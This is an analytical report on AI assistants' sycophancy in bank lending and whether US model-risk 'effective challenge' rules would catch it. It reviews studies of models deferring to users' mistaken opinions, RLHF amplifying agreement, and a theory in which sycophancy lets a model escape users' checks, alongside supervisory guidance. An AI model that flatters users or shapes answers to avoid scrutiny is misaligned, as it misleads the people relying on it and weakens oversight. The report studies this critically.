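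The recommendations in that experiment were fixed in advance. A sycophantic recommendation would be close to the user's first choice, so even someone who gave it only partial weight would have little reason to change that choice. The harm would be a missed correction, which is much harder to see in the final portfolio than a bad switch.

### Personalising without giving in

Models adapt to a client's circumstances, as a good advisor should. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that a language model lowered its recommended saving rate by about 10 percentage points when people mentioned financial hardship and raised it by about 4 points when they mentioned inflation or a possible recession. Both responses are broadly consistent with economic theory, so a test that counted every change as sycophancy would misclassify them.

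But models' recommendations may depend much more on some facts about a client than on others. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four GPT models build portfolios for 1,000 made-up clients, then fitted simpler statistical models to see which client details predicted the recommendations. Clients' self-described risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models. Age and investment timeline mattered much less, and income hardly at all. For the largest model, GPT-5.4, the weight was spread more widely across the client details.

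This suggests that a client's choice of words can outweigh his circumstances, though it isn't a measure of sycophancy, because risk tolerance is a legitimate input. Someone who calls himself aggressive after a good year in the market, but needs the money in two years, may get a portfolio that suits his description of himself but not his deadline.

In *High-Stakes Personalization*, Sawant (2026) considers an investment assistant actively harmful if it keeps confirming its user's beliefs. His system, InvestMate, records why an investor bought each holding and what would prove the reasoning wrong. It checks these conditions against the market every day and warns investors who break their own rules, for example by buying more of a falling stock after resolving never to do so.

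Sawant describes a design but offers no controlled test of it. The idea is still useful because it turns stored information about a user into grounds for disagreement. For example, the assistant could challenge the loan officer by citing a note that he once rejected a similar add-back because the costs kept recurring.

### Where assistants hold firm

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general sycophancy problem in finance. The study ran 3,360 conversations in which seven models advised an investor. Some investments were legitimate and others were plain frauds, such as a fund promising 40% a year with no volatility. The investor began by either asking for an honest assessment or showing enthusiasm, then pressed the model twice more.

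Investors' enthusiasm didn't weaken the models' warnings. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is an unambiguous fraud warning, the average score for the riskiest group was 4.64 with an enthusiastic investor and 4.57 with a neutral one. Models went from not endorsing an investment to endorsing it in only 9 of 3,350 observations. GPT-4o mini's warnings fell by 2.33 points after the first round of pressure, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger.

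Powdthavee also put 1,201 American adults in the advisor's role. They endorsed 13% to 14% of the frauds before any pressure, and the models endorsed none. The participants were lay people, so the result doesn't show that an assistant is better than a loan officer. The models also endorsed the legitimate funds less often than the humans did, 44% of the time compared with 78%, so some of their resistance may come from a general caution about endorsing anything.

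Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also tested by Zhao and colleagues, and it lost at least 25 points on FinanceBench when the prompt contained preferences. The two results are compatible. Powdthavee suggests that developers train models to put avoiding harm above pleasing the user, and an obvious scam would trigger that training, but a disputed accounting ratio probably wouldn't. He also warns that real frauds are rarely as clear as the ones he tested. The officer's add-back is much closer to the accounting ratio, since it is a routine adjustment that is sometimes right.

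Assistants can also correct people's mistakes. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, had people talk with a chatbot about a financial misconception they held. When the researchers told the chatbot to correct the misconception, belief in it fell by about 49 points more than among people who did an unrelated task, on a scale from −100 to 100. In another experiment, the effect of such a conversation was still present 10 days later.

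A chatbot told only to discuss the misconception had no such effect on average, but 27.6% of the people who used it came away with their belief strengthened by at least 5 points, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. People who wrote down their reasons without AI also became more entrenched, but less often. The researchers note that GPT-4o was inconsistent about several of the misconceptions, agreeing with them on one attempt and disagreeing on the next. Its failure to object may therefore have been due to uncertainty as well as sycophancy.

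This is encouraging for banks, which write their assistants' instructions. But the researchers knew which beliefs were wrong before the conversations began. A bank can't tell its assistant to correct the officer's mistake about the add-back unless it already knows he has made one.

Models can also resist changing their decisions. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American stocks. Most models showed preferences, such as for the biggest companies. The researchers then strengthened the arguments against a model's preference. Even when the opposing arguments predicted a 15% price move and the supporting ones only 5%, most models changed their decision less than 60% of the time.

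The arguments were artificial and the models are now old. Lee and colleagues also note that newer reasoning models could compare the numbers. A model that resists evidence may still defer to users. For example, it could ignore a weak quarter's results at a company it tends to recommend, yet give in when an analyst says he dislikes the stock. And if the analyst happens to like the large companies the model already tends to recommend, its agreement may look like sycophancy even though it would have recommended them to anyone.

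*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) most broadly challenges the assumption that sycophantic advice makes decisions worse. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average. Most of the experts Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. The model was measurably sycophantic, offering more considerations on the user's side and using flattering language, but the information in its advice generally outweighed this. Participants didn't prefer greater sycophancy, which conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people rated sycophantic replies higher.

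So a moderately sycophantic assistant may well be better than none, although Schwardmann also found that making the model more sycophantic weakened the benefit. Banks face a somewhat different choice, because a loan officer without an assistant still has colleagues. If he asks the assistant instead of a sceptical credit analyst, he could face less challenge than before, even if using the assistant is better than thinking alone.

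### What anyone has measured inside a bank

There appears to be no published measurement of sycophancy in an assistant that a bank's own staff use. In October 2026, American Banker published *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026), which covered warnings from bank leaders and academics that AI can bolster bad decisions and reduce diversity of thought. Choi and colleagues mention a field experiment in which a savings bank's customers received AI advice before investing, but it studied customers rather than staff, used a specialised system, and didn't test for sycophancy.

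Banks may have run tests that they haven't published. Without those, the results above are at best a rough guide, because a bank's assistant includes more than the underlying model, such as the bank's own instructions. Powdthavee found that instructions designed to maximise user satisfaction weakened fraud warnings by 0.44 points on his scale, although every answer still contained a warning. A bank's instructions might have a similar effect, which a vendor's test of the model alone would not reveal.

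## What effective challenge requires

US supervisors have defined effective challenge twice. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to that year's guidance, defines it as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Such challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to "objective experts" who evaluate model risk and bring about changes at every stage from development to monitoring. They need suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

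The two lists contain much the same conditions, but the 2011 text explains how a bank can secure each one, while the 2026 text mostly leaves this to the bank. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, adopted in 2017, reproduces the full 2011 text.

| What challengers need | How a bank could secure it (2011) | What remains in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to look for faults | Separation from development, no stake in the verdict, pay tied to the quality of reviews, a culture that encourages questions | Sufficient independence, attention to conflicts of interest |
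| The ability to find them | Technical and modelling skills, familiarity with the business line | Appropriate expertise |
| The power to get them fixed | Explicit authority to challenge and escalate, senior backing, authority to restrict a model's use | Standing and influence to effect any change |

### What each condition involves

People who build a model, and people waiting to use it, usually want the bank to approve it. In 2011 the agencies therefore wanted validators who weren't responsible for developing or using the model and had no stake in whether it passed. They also suggested tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their work, including how critical and unbiased it was. The 2026 guidance mentions neither pay nor culture.

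Replacing "incentives" with "independence" leaves out the validator's motivation. A validator in a separate department may have no stake in a new assistant, but she may also have no reason to spend three weeks looking for its faults. If her manager counts how many reviews she finishes each quarter, she has a reason to keep each review short.

Challenging an AI assistant effectively requires both technical knowledge and knowledge of the business. Someone who understands language models but not lending may not realise that a company can't add back to earnings a cost it pays every year. A veteran credit officer would see that at once, but might never think to test the assistant by asking the same question twice with a different opinion attached. The 2011 guidance called for technical expertise as well as "a significant degree of familiarity" with the business line. It also treated a model's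 developer as an important source of information, but not an objective or sufficient one.

Influence means that a validator's findings lead to action. Under the 2011 guidance, validators could escalate their findings, and control staff had the authority to restrict a model. A bank was supposed to reject a model if its deficiencies were too severe to fix. The agencies also suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. This is a good test of influence because a record of changed models is harder to create than a title or a reporting line. The 2026 text doesn't include this test.

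Another omission matters more for sycophancy. The 2011 guidance warned that challenge from a model's users may be weak, partly because they are less inclined to question results that favour them. It told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well. The 2026 guidance still welcomes users' questions but drops the warning. That warning applies to a loan officer whose add-back the assistant has just approved, although the agencies wrote it about quantitative models more than a decade before his assistant existed.

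An omission doesn't necessarily mean the agencies have changed their minds. The law firm Davis Polk notes that many people found the 2011 guidance too prescriptive, and that the agencies intended the new guidance to set out principles. A bank can still use the older text as a manual.

### Rigour and structure

The 2026 guidance makes the quality of validation depend on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". That wording can be read in two ways.

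On one reading, the new sentence changes little and is only a reminder that having a separate validation team doesn't prove that anyone did a good review. In 2011 the agencies already described independence as "not an end in itself" and wanted banks to judge it by actions and outcomes. They accepted that developers and users might be the best people to do some validation work, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. The OCC's 2021 booklet for examiners recognised that in small banks developers and validators might both report to one person. It suggested extra controls, such as having a management committee vote on disputes, typically without that person taking part.

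Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* supports a looser reading, that the agencies now care more about the quality of the review than about strict organisational independence. The 2026 text drops the general rule that validators should not be developers or users, and the requirement for an independent check on any validation that developers do themselves. The OCC withdrew its booklet, which included the committee vote, on the day the new guidance came out. A bank could now let the team that built an assistant validate it and argue that the review was rigorous.

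The first reading fits the text better, because independence is still part of the definition of effective challenge. But banks may be more likely to follow the looser reading, especially when validators are scarce and the business wants its assistant quickly.

Rigour also depends partly on independence. A team that chooses its own tests and hopes to launch in June has little reason to look for one that could delay the launch until September. If it leaves out a test for sycophancy, its report won't look incomplete, but any problem the test would have found will be missing from it.

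### Validation, audit, second opinions and sign-offs

Validation is a set of checks, whereas effective challenge concerns who examines a model and what they can do about their findings. A bank can have validation without effective challenge. For example, a contractor might run every test in the plan and report that an AI assistant changes its advice to suit the user, but nobody at the bank has to respond. Challenge can also happen outside validation, as when a risk manager reads the proposal for a credit assistant and persuades the bank to limit it to searching documents.

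Internal auditors check that challenge is taking place. Under the 2011 guidance, they were to judge whether validators had the right incentives to discover and report deficiencies, and auditors who had done some of the validation were not to take part in that assessment. An audit could therefore conclude that a bank's validators are capable, independent and influential without determining whether the bank's AI assistant is sycophantic.

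A second opinion has no force, because an officer who dislikes a colleague's answer about his add-back can ask somebody else. An approver can stop the loan, but her sign-off may involve very little analysis. Her signature looks the same whether she spent an hour on the accounts or a minute on the summary. A sign-off also covers only one loan. Even if she spots the recurring costs and rejects the add-back, the assistant will give the next officer the same bad advice.

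The OCC's 2021 booklet treated "effective challenge" as another term for "credible challenge", which it also expected from a bank's directors when they questioned management. So the idea applies to people's judgements as well as models.

### Why subordinates say yes

Supervisors may need to tell banks to let experts disagree because even a sensible employer can discourage disagreement without meaning to, as Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss needs an estimate of something. He has a rough one, and his employee can produce a better one by working hard. If nobody will find out the truth in time, the boss can judge the employee only by how close the two estimates are.

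Suppose a head of lending judges 100 add-backs and gets 70 right. An analyst who studies the accounts gets 90 right, and the two make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 66 add-backs, 63 that both get right and 3 that both get wrong. An analyst who tossed a coin would agree with the head of lending on only about 50. Agreement is therefore reasonable evidence that the analyst did the work, and a bonus for agreeing gives the analyst a reason to read the accounts.

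But if the analyst learns what the head of lending thinks, he can repeat it in all 100 cases, and he will then be right in only 70. If he had honestly reported his own view, he would have corrected 27 of his boss's 30 mistakes and been wrong in 7 cases where his boss was right.

A bigger bonus makes this worse. If the analyst would give up $1,000 to avoid reporting something he doesn't believe, a $500 bonus for each agreement leaves him honest, but a $2,000 bonus doesn't. The bank could scrap the bonus, but he would then have less reason to do the work. Prendergast concludes that it may still be best for firms to avoid incentive pay to keep employees honest. He also expects the desire to conform to make decision-making more centralised.

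Economists have questioned whether this is unavoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that an optimally designed contract can get an employee both to work hard and to tell the truth. Their result suggests that the 2011 guidance was right to address how banks pay validators.

Overcoming Bias makes a different objection. Bosses who wanted good estimates would hide their opinions until the employee had reported, yet bosses with yes men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests that these bosses want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

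There is some experimental evidence that workers conform to win their managers' favour. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, whose abstract appears in Club Troppo's *The Gravitational Pull towards Groupthink* (2012), let workers change their stated opinions after learning their manager's. They found that workers conformed for this reason and that managers favoured those who shared their opinions. In one version of the experiment, pay was random, so the researchers could estimate how much workers would conform with nothing to gain.

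The conditions for effective challenge address each part of the problem. A validator who gains nothing from the developer's approval has no reason to repeat the developer's opinion. Competence makes her more like the analyst who is right 90 times than the one who tosses a coin. Without influence, her 27 corrections would go unused.

### How far the analogy holds

An assistant trained on human approval resembles the analyst in an important way. The people who rate its answers often can't check the facts, so they use their own opinions as a rough measure of quality, as the head of lending does. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens as training pushes harder for high ratings. If every answer that agrees with a mistaken user scores higher than every correction by the same amount, $\Delta$, their formula simplifies to

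$$\frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{correct the user})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{\beta \Delta}$$

Here $p$ is how often the model agreed before this training, and $\beta$ is how strongly the training favours high scores. With the gap of 0.41 from the earlier example of 100 raters, each extra unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. Even if the raters' preference stayed the same, a model that started by agreeing with mistaken users 30% of the time would do so 39% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 59% at $\beta = 3$ and 76% at $\beta = 5$.

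The researchers also checked how often real reward models favour agreement. For each test question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting harder for high scores increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Approval training is therefore less damaging than a boss who always rewards agreement. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that much of the sycophancy in small open models was there before preference training.

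Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception. They haven't tested this. If they are right, a bank should be wary of using its own staff's thumbs-up ratings to adjust its assistant, because staff nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

A yes man also knows better than he lets on, but it is less clear whether an assistant does. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work that traced sycophancy to a model's later layers, where a push towards the user's opinion overrides facts the model has learned. The assistant that rejects the add-back when the officer asks neutrally can evidently produce the right answer. But the same work suggests that sycophancy may arise while the model is generating its answer, not from choosing among answers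 it already has, so there may be no finished honest report to uncover.

The comparison between analysts and AI assistants does not extend to remedies. An employer can change an analyst's bonus or move him to another department. An assistant has no career, and its AI company largely settled its tendencies in training, using ratings from people who have never met the loan officer, so changing its place on the organisation chart would achieve nothing. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) describes chatbots as complacent rather than as the yes men of the popular picture.

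An assistant is easier to test than an analyst in one way. A validator can ask it about the add-back, clear its memory, and ask again with an opinion included in the question. An analyst would remember the first conversation and probably guess why she was asking again.

### Agreement as a way to avoid checks

Sycophancy might also benefit an AI company even if nobody rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) describes a company that wants its model to look as reliable in the user's field as in the fields the company advertises. A highly reliable source needs to hedge less towards what everyone already believes, so its answers tend to be bold. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best to make a weaker model exaggerate.

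The result can reverse if users mainly check answers that surprise them. They then rarely check answers close to their own opinion, so those answers are unlikely to expose the model as unreliable. In one numerical example, users hardly ever check unsurprising answers and check about a quarter of very surprising ones, and the company's best policy moves about 85% of the model's assessments closer to what the user already thinks. When users check a quarter of all answers regardless of surprise, the best policy instead exaggerates by about 19%.

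This result is theoretical and doesn't show that any AI company trains its models this way. But the 2026 guidance calls for business managers to ask questions particularly when outcomes are unexpected, and in the theoretical model, this pattern of checking can give a company an incentive to make its assistant sycophantic. Asking staff to check everything wouldn't solve the problem in that model either, because it would only replace flattery with exaggeration. A more promising approach is to have validators measure the assistant's reliability on the bank's own questions, since the company's incentive to distort answers depends on users not knowing that reliability.

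### An assistant can be challenged or be the challenger

So far the assistant has been the thing that people challenge. Validators examine it, and if they find a serious fault, the bank changes it or restricts its use. The conditions for effective challenge apply to the validators.

When the loan officer asks whether his add-back is fair, though, he is using the assistant to challenge his own judgment. The assistant might well be competent, since it can read the accounts and the lending policy faster than any colleague. It earns no bonus from the loan and doesn't report to the officer, but it still isn't independent if its answer depends on his opinion. It also has no influence, because he can ignore its objections, reword the question or leave the exchange out of his memo.

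At best, then, the assistant provides a second opinion, but the bank may treat it as more than that. If the officer writes in the memo that he checked his adjustment with the assistant, the approver may feel reassured and examine the accounts less closely herself. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers increased people's trust in the AI, so staff may place the most trust in the assistants that are worst at challenging them.

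An assistant's success in one role is weak evidence that it will succeed in the other. A bank might approve an assistant for finding and summarising documents after testing whether its summaries are accurate. That approval would not cover staff asking it to judge their decisions. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. A bank that wants its assistant to challenge people could borrow the 2011 test of influence and count how often the assistant's objections led an officer to change a memo. The bank would also need to check that the objections were sound, or it might reward an assistant for being difficult.

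A sycophantic assistant can mislead validators too. A validator who tells an assistant that she thinks her review is thorough and asks whether she has missed anything needs an honest answer as much as the loan officer does.

### The argument to test

Supervisors can rely on effective challenge to catch sycophantic assistants only if five things are true:

1. The standards reach AI assistants, even though the agencies left generative AI outside the 2026 guidance.
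2. Validation looks for sycophancy, and not just for wrong answers to neutral questions.
3. A test can measure sycophancy and distinguish it from random variation and from reasonable responses to new evidence.
4. The people who challenge the assistant are independent of those who want it in use, and can force the bank to change or restrict it.
5. Supervisors can act when a bank fails to do this itself.

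A conscientious bank could catch sycophancy in an AI advisor without pressure from supervisors if it had a suitable test, someone willing to run it, and people with the power to act on the result. The scope of the standards and the supervisors' powers matter mainly for banks that would not otherwise look for the problem.

An ignored finding would be much easier to notice than a missing test. If validators find that the assistant approves bad add-backs for officers who favor them, and the head of lending refuses to restrict it, an auditor or examiner can at least discover the written finding. If nobody tests for sycophancy, the bank's records will look the same as if the assistant had passed.

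## Whether the guidance applies to AI assistants

The loan officer's assistant faces effective challenge only if someone at the bank decides it should. For years, that decision seemed to depend on whether an assistant counted as a "model". US agencies have since excluded generative AI, which produces new text or other content, from their model risk guidance. This settles the question of definition but leaves most of the decision to the bank.

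### Is the loan assistant a model?

In 2011 the agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". They described three components, which take in data and assumptions, turn them into estimates, and translate the estimates into useful business information. The inputs could be qualitative, such as an expert's judgement, as long as the output was quantitative.

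The guidance clearly applies to a model that predicts loan defaults. Such a model uses a borrower's accounts to calculate a probability of default, such as 2%, and reports it as a risk grade.

The assistant arguably fits the definition too. A language model predicts the next word by using a statistical technique to calculate a probability for each candidate, and those probabilities are quantitative estimates. Software then picks the words and displays them, which is roughly what the 2011 guidance described as translating estimates into business information. On this view, the answer about the add-back is an estimate expressed in English.

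However, these estimates are predictions about text, not about the borrower's cash flow. The officer never sees the 70% probability that the next word is "reasonable", and nothing that later happens to the company could prove it right or wrong. He sees a paragraph of opinion, which may include the ratio of 1.28, but that ratio comes from adding and dividing, which a spreadsheet could do. A literal reading of the 2011 definition probably excludes this answer.

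But if the officer asks the same assistant to grade the borrower from 1 to 10, or to estimate how much of the $0.4 million will recur next year, the output is a number about the borrower, and it would be hard to deny that the assistant is working as a model. Whether the software counts as a model therefore depends on how the officer words his question. Sycophancy affects both kinds of answer, since an officer who says he likes the company could get a generous grade as easily as a favorable paragraph.

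A bank might instead consider the effect of the assistant's opinion, which can determine whether the add-back counts and so whether the loan passes. This is a good reason to treat the assistant like a model, but it doesn't show that the 2011 definition required banks to do so.

The OCC's 2021 booklet for examiners listed chatbots and credit underwriting among banks' uses of AI and called for sound risk management "regardless of how AI is classified", according to the reference site State of AI. The OCC expected banks to match their controls to the risk of each use. A validator who wanted to test the loan assistant could cite the booklet and skip the argument about next-word probabilities. The OCC withdrew the booklet in April 2026 together with the 2011 guidance.

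### What the 2026 guidance covers

The new definition of a model is narrower because it requires a "complex" quantitative method and no longer lists mathematical theories alongside statistical, economic and financial ones. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expressly exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. So neither the formula that produces the 1.28 nor a rule that rejects every loan below 1.25 is a model.

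The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The FDIC set a $1 billion threshold when it adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017. A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still need the guidance if it has many complex models or does business that community banks traditionally don't. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they don't have to validate their models every year.

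JPMorganChase, Citigroup and Bank of America each have far more than $30 billion in assets. A $5 billion bank that buys a credit assistant from a vendor is well below that size and probably has few people who could test the assistant.

The guidance doesn't cover the loan assistant at a bank of any size, though, because the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (AI agents) in a footnote to the definition. They describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving." The principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

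The agencies exclude language models because they are new and change quickly. They did not argue that the output isn't a quantitative estimate, and they call these systems "models" in the same footnote. This exclusion should presumably end once the technology is familiar, whereas one based on the kind of output would have no obvious end.

*SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, argues that because agents produce actions rather than estimates, validators have to check whether an action is authorised, reversible and bounded, instead of whether an estimate is accurate. It also points out that the guidance assumes a person will decide what to do with a model's output, whereas agents act without that person's decision.

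These are good reasons to treat payment-making agents differently. They hardly apply to the loan assistant, which takes no action and leaves the decision to the officer. In both respects it is more like an ordinary credit model than an agent, yet the footnote excludes it along with the agents.

The guidance doesn't define "generative" or "agentic", which matters because an assistant usually combines several systems. The loan officer's assistant might use a search system to find the accounts, a loan-default model to score the borrower and a language model to write the answer. The default model is in scope, but the language model is not. The search system ranks passages by how closely they match the question, and it might be in scope if someone treats its match scores as estimates.

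A bank could therefore validate the default model thoroughly and learn nothing about sycophancy. For example, the default model might correctly give a borrower a 6% chance of default, while the language model tells a hopeful officer that 6% is manageable for the sector and warns a neutral one that it is high.

### What the exclusion leaves to banks

For any tool that the guidance doesn't cover, the footnote leaves a bank's own risk management and governance practices to "guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls." Banks still can't ignore the risks, but this is a bit circular, because a bank's practices are supposed to determine what its practices should be.

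Two banks could buy the same assistant and control it differently. The first might add it to its model inventory, document its purpose and have validators test it before launch. The second might treat it as office software, so its security team checks that customer data can't leak and its lawyers check the contract, but nobody reviews the answers. Both banks have let their own practices guide the controls, but only the first has any chance of discovering how the assistant responds when an officer says he thinks an add-back is fair.

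A bank can choose to apply the principles that the agencies reserved for other models to its AI assistants, and some of them fit fairly well. For example, the agencies suggest that banks monitor the conditions under which a model they consider immaterial could become material. An assistant launched to summarise policies has already met such a condition if lenders now consult it about cash-flow adjustments.

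The agencies also want banks to consider aggregate risk, including the risk from relying on the same data or methods in many places. A wrong answer about one add-back affects one loan, but a thousand loan officers may be using the same language model, and most of them hope their loans will pass. If the assistant gives way to all of them, the errors won't cancel out, because nearly all will make borrowers look stronger.

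### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the OCC considers the framework the first guidance on how examiners should probe banks' use of AI. The OCC notes that the 2026 model risk principles apply only to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic AI. Its examples of relevant uses include credit decisions and risk management.

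The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Examiners will be assessing the same human-in-the-loop arrangement in banks.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The table shows the ones most relevant to the loan assistant. The middle column draws on the OCC's text and on Morrison Foerster's summary. The questions in the last column are illustrations and don't come from the OCC.

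| Component | What it involves | What an examiner could ask about the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defined purpose and permitted use | What the system is and isn't designed to do, and when a person may need to review its work | Is it meant to judge adjustments to cash flow, or only to find documents? |
| Human-in-the-loop controls | Review and approval before anyone uses an output | Does the approver see the question as well as the answer? |
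| Model risk management | Some principles of model risk management, adapted to the use | Has anyone outside the project validated it? |
| Data governance | The data that the system receives, and new data from prompts, logs and feedback | What does it store about each officer, and does that change its conclusions? |
| Performance monitoring | Average performance, and rare events that could cause material harm | How often is it wrong when the officer is wrong? |
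| Testing | Range, rigour, frequency and independence that depend on materiality | Has anyone asked it the same question with and without an opinion? |
| Internal audit and independent challenge | Part of the evidence that controls keep working | Who can object to the assistant, and has an objection ever changed it? |

An examiner who already understood sycophancy could therefore raise it under almost any of these components, but none of their titles concerns the quality of advice, so they would be little help to an examiner who had never heard of it. Morrison Foerster's descriptions of the components on human review, model risk and monitoring don't mention over-reliance or agreement with users. The purpose heading is about the actions a system may execute, which suits an agent much better than an adviser.

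The data governance component may be more useful for catching sycophancy than it looks. Zhao and colleagues found that notes about a user's preferences damaged most models' answers more than open disagreement did. An examiner who asked what the assistant remembers about its users, even if only for privacy reasons, would be asking about something close to one of the main causes of sycophancy.

Independence is weaker in the framework than in the model risk guidance, where it is part of the definition of effective challenge, although banks can decide how rigorous a review each model needs. Under the framework, according to Morrison Foerster, certain model risk principles "may be instructive", and a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work based on the consequences of failure, how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary and how far it relies on outside suppliers.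 Some of these factors call for more independent review of an assistant, but a bank that thinks the consequences of failure are small could decide that the project team's own tests are enough.

### Drafting help and moving money

How much attention an assistant gets will therefore depend a lot on its risk classification. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC says a classification may rest on the potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how far the system acts in place of people) and the degree of human oversight, and not on the technology's sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model limited to "internal drafting assistance".

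This is sensible as a general rule, and it corrects the tendency to worry most about the most capable system. But a bank could easily use it to put the loan assistant in a low tier, because the assistant drafts documents for staff and moves no money. The officer makes the recommendation and a second person approves the loan, so the bank has transferred no agency and has plenty of human oversight.

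But sycophancy weakens both the officer's check and the approver's, so a classification that gives both full credit would overstate the protection they provide.

The assistant's mistakes can also be harder to detect and reverse than an agent's. Suppose an agent can refund customers up to $500. A wrong refund appears in the accounts the next day, and the bank can often recover the money. If the assistant helps justify a loan that the borrower can't service, the bank may not find out for two years, and by then it can't simply cancel the loan. Morrison Foerster lists reversibility and financial impact among the factors a bank may consider, and on those factors the assistant could well be riskier.

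"Internal drafting assistance" describes an assistant that shortens paragraphs, but a lender may also ask the same assistant whether an adjustment is justified, which the description doesn't really cover. A bank would classify the assistant more realistically by the most consequential task people give it than by the description in the original project proposal.

All of this is advice to examiners. The OCC says that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it does not expect banks to assess their own use of AI against the document. Many probably will anyway. Schroeder observes that banks typically comply closely with this kind of guidance although it isn't legally binding. A bank that prepares for each of the sixteen components will have an inventory,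 an owner for each assistant and some test results, but the tests may not cover sycophancy, depending on who designs them.

### The promised request for information

When the agencies excluded generative AI in April, they also said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". Before writing guidance, agencies often use such requests to formally invite comments from banks and others. The request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI.

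On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Without it, people have no obvious occasion to tell the agencies that an assistant's answers can depend on what the user believes.

Guidance may come by another route. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) inferred this from the OCC's twice-yearly report on risks to banks. But the passages the law firm highlights are about criminals using AI for fraud and cyberattacks, and banks using it to defend themselves. The framework that followed in November was for examiners, so banks still have no generative AI counterpart to the 2026 guidance.

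Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners now ask about AI in every routine examination, both in writing and in person, with lending among the areas they cover. The agencies treat this mainly as fact-finding and have not mandated specific practices.

Fact-finding can help, because a bank that has to describe how it tests its lending assistant may realise that it tests it only with neutral questions.

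### What state examiners add

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, as Pape (2026) notes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI.

The 79% is a share of banks by number, not by size. Most of the largest US banks have national charters, which puts them under the OCC, while state-chartered banks include many small ones. The state guide therefore reaches banks that the federal documents mostly miss. For example, the 2026 guidance is generally not meant for a state-chartered bank with $5 billion in assets, and the OCC's framework is for examiners who don't examine state-chartered banks. The state guide may be the only one of the three documents that anyone applies to that bank's credit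 assistant.

A small bank is also likely to depend on its vendor for any testing. If a state examiner asks for test results, the bank will probably have to pass the request on, and a vendor that gets the same request from a dozen customers has a reason to run the test. The test would help only if the examiner asked for results on sycophancy. The questions are optional, so examiners in two states could ask about different things when reviewing the same product.

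### Rules in other countries

CRA describes international approaches to AI and model risk as increasingly divergent. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has a supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, and Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions has Guideline E-23. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has proposed guidelines specifically on AI risk. The EU's AI Act is a general law that applies alongside its banking rules.

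| Rules | Who they apply to, and from when | Do they cover the loan assistant? | Do they ask for independent challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, SS1/23 | Banks with approval to use internal models for capital requirements, since May 2024 | Probably | Yes, through independent validation |
| Canada, E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions, from May 2027 | Yes | Yes, in proportion to risk |
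| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions, as proposed in November 2025 | Yes | Yes, mainly for higher-risk uses |
| EU, AI Act | Providers and users of AI in general, in stages | Not as high-risk for a company loan, but possibly for a consumer loan | Mostly no, since providers of credit systems assess themselves |

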